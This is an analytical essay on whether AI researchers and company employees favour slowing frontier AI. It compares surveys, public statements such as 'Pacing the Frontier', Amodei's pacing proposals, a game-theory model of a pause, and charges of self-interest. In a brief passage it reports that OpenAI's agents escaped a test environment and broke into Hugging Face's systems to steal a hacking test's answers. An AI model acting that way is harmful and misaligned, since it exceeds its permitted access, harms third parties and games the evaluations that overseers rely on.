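In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. In 2024, 40% of the London respondents rejected maximum speed, and in 2026 more than half of another group reportedly wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. These figures don't establish a rising trend, because they come from different groups and measure different views.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 16% of respondents chose "much faster", and 38% chose either that or "somewhat faster". In the London survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. AI Impacts' respondents could have produced the same figure if everyone who chose "much faster" and some of those who chose "somewhat faster" had agreed with the London statement. The two surveys' results could therefore have come from people with the same views.

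The gap between 35% in 2023 and more than half in 2026 is harder to explain away, and may reflect a real change in opinion, since researchers have had plenty of new reasons to reconsider. But AI Impacts asked in 2023 about AI progress of every kind, while the 2026 result concerns frontier AI. A researcher who wants to halt only frontier models might have answered "current speed" or "other" in 2023 and joined the majority in 2026 without changing their mind.

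Differences between samples can produce a false trend too. Suppose that 40% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable want maximum speed, and 15% of other researchers do. A survey with equal numbers of each group would find 27.5% in favour, and one in which 80% think AGI is inevitable would find 35%. The organisation running a survey can also affect who takes part. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he had declined the AI Impacts survey because of its questions, but he was a member of the panel behind the AAAI study.

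Measuring a trend requires asking the same question again and recruiting people in the same way. AI Impacts is in the best position to do this. If its 2024 round repeated the pace question, comparing the answers with those from 2023 would give better evidence of how opinion is changing than all the other surveys together.

| Survey | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023, 646 answers | Which rate of global AI progress over five years would make you "most optimistic for humanity's future"? | 38% faster, 27% current speed, 35% slower |
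| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024, 4,260 respondents | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024, 3,718 answers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 1.6% named its speed, 1.0% named progress stalling |
| AAAI, published March 2025, up to 475 answers | Priority for systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, or for pursuing AGI directly | 77% to 23% |
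| Survey reported by Sandle, November 2026, sample unknown | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development (exact wording unknown) | More than half in favour |

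## Signed statements: the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the 2026 call to pace frontier AI

AI researchers have also signed public statements. In May 2023, hundreds of them joined other public figures in saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Neither group asked for an immediate slowdown, though some signers want one.

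### Extinction, a pause and a ban

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center, a non-profit that works to reduce such risks, said people found it hard to speak up about the most severe dangers of AI. It hoped to make this easier by showing how many experts were worried.

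Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, were among the first to sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also among the first, but no leaders of Meta were. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* reported more than 300 signatories on the first day, 30 May 2023. Later growth is hard to trace because the Center's page has a form for adding one's name but no running total. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) still referred to "hundreds of leading researchers". Some signatories are not researchers; of the first fifty names on the page, the Center labels 29 as AI scientists and 21 as other notable figures, such as Bill Gates and a US congressman.

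The sentence does not mention the speed of AI progress. Governments can make pandemics a priority by funding vaccines and tracking new viruses, without slowing biological research. Likewise, someone could sign the statement because they want more safety research or stricter testing, and they could even want faster AI progress.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a much more specific signed statement. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. It said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

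Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. So did Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, whom The Decoder listed among the pause letter's backers. Elon Musk signed only the pause letter. Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed only the statement on extinction.

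Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI, so nobody could have used the extra time well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he also signed the statement on extinction after declining to sign the pause letter. He complains that people have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about extinction, as if they must all have wanted a pause.

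In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that can greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that such AI is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The ban would limit AI's capabilities rather than its pace of development, so a person could sign and still want faster progress on AI short of superintelligence. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that enforcing such a ban would require a global body with almost unchecked power.

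### The option to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, the employees wrote that leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that progress will then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

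The 2026 signers don't say what the tools would be, how slow AI progress should be, or when to slow it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), he says they "don't want a pause" but do want to be able to pause later, with support from a third party. That support might include checking that rivals have slowed down.

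The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

A copy of the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number soon rose to 1,171 and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, reached 1,324 in early August. By September it was 1,386. More than four fifths of the September signatories had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably gathered most of the names before publication.

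The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

About a hundred signatories added comments, which range widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI went well beyond the shared text, writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Sutskever was more guarded, saying he thinks pacing will work only if countries do it together and warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help make the possible need for coordination widely known, but would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

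The employees' statement had support from company leadership. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day or so, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### The calls and objections of September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 went further than the July statement. He wrote that companies must slow down improvements to their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

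Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

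Altman agreed that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though still rapid, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws because he thought market forces were enough. Zuckerberg's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so an employee's signature doesn't reveal the company's position.

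President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said whoever wins with AI wins, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given the main argument against a slowdown, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." However, Amodei writes that a later White House accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to the first step in his plan.

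Bessent's argument is good against slowing down alone, but much weaker against an agreement that each side can check. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to study when two rival states would each gain by pausing work on superintelligence. A simplified version of their model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose two equally capable states can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and each state that races has a separate 15% chance of causing a disaster that costs both of them $C$. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect

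$$0.85 - 0.15C$$

which beats 0.5 only if $C$ is below about 2.3. If the other state is racing anyway, then racing beats pausing as long as $C$ is below about 2.8. So both states race if a disaster is less than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 2.8 times as bad. In between, each should pause if it trusts the other to do so, and race if it doesn't.

If the risk is 1% instead of 15%, both thresholds rise to about 49. The case for an agreement therefore depends heavily on how likely a disaster is, which researchers disagree about. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on the AI Impacts survey, which can't support such an exact figure. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban.

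### How signatures differ from survey answers

AI Impacts reported how many people it invited and how many didn't answer, but nobody has published how many people saw one of these statements and declined to sign. If 2,000 employees considered "Pacing the Frontier", 69% of them signed it, but if 20,000 did, only 7% signed. The statement therefore can't show what share of AI company employees support it, or confirm the majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI in the survey reported in November 2026.

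The totals also can't show which demand is most popular, because different people could sign each text:

| Text | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone | 31,810 |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | AI experts and public figures | Hundreds |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone | 134,015 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,386 by September 2026 |

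Unlike a survey, a petition can't record disagreement. In October 2023, AI Impacts' respondents split almost evenly between faster and slower progress, but the pause letter seven months earlier could only have collected names from one side. People who don't sign may disagree, dislike one phrase, worry about their job or not have seen the text. Ball opposed the Statement on Superintelligence, but by September 2026 he was working at OpenAI and warning, according to Axios, that humans could lose control of AI.

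People who sign may not agree with every word either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that some signatories of the pause letter didn't fully agree with it, and that most had no part in writing it. Pranksters also added false names before the institute improved its checks. Learning why people signed takes interviews, like those in Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) with a sample of the letter's early signatories. Nobody seems to have done similar interviews for "Pacing the Frontier".

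A private survey answer carries almost no risk, while Pachocki and Kaplan put their names to a request that could lead governments to restrict their own employers. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of what they will defend in public than anonymous answers would be, though signing doesn't make them typical of AI researchers.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have accused the companies of using safety to win favourable rules or an easier market. One critic, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, wrote after the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports his comment and the complaint that big labs want rules that would protect them from new competitors.

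The usual reply to Sinofsky is that less careful rivals would take the lead. That is a fair reason not to stop altogether, but it doesn't show that a company can do nothing by itself. OpenAI, for example, survived a pause in its own model training that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced.

The complaint about competitors is harder to answer. The EconoTimes article *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, points out that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller companies, especially Chinese ones. A voluntary slowdown might also head off stricter laws and give the leading companies time to earn back what they have spent. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. But established rivals share an interest in keeping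 newcomers out, so their agreement doesn't show that the complaint is wrong.

The same article suggests, implausibly, that a pause could be a convenient excuse for a plateau in AI performance. In the week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

In a more careful critique, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. If they earn far less than the company employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in it. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have government authority.

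Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation despite accusations of "regulatory capture", or bending rules to suit the companies they should restrain. He says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his account of his own company, so it is weak evidence. His November essay does answer part of Karpf's objection, because it proposes legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

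Self-interest also can't explain why people with little to gain signed. Bengio and Russell are professors, and they signed the pause letter when the heads of the leading labs did not. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Some opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI companies buy to go faster.

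So the charge is a good reason to examine the details of companies' proposals, but not to dismiss the danger they describe. A better test of their sincerity is whether they support rules that would cost them more than their rivals. Karpf notes that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and audits that the company already does, which would cost it little. New York politician Alex Bores wrote on X that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.
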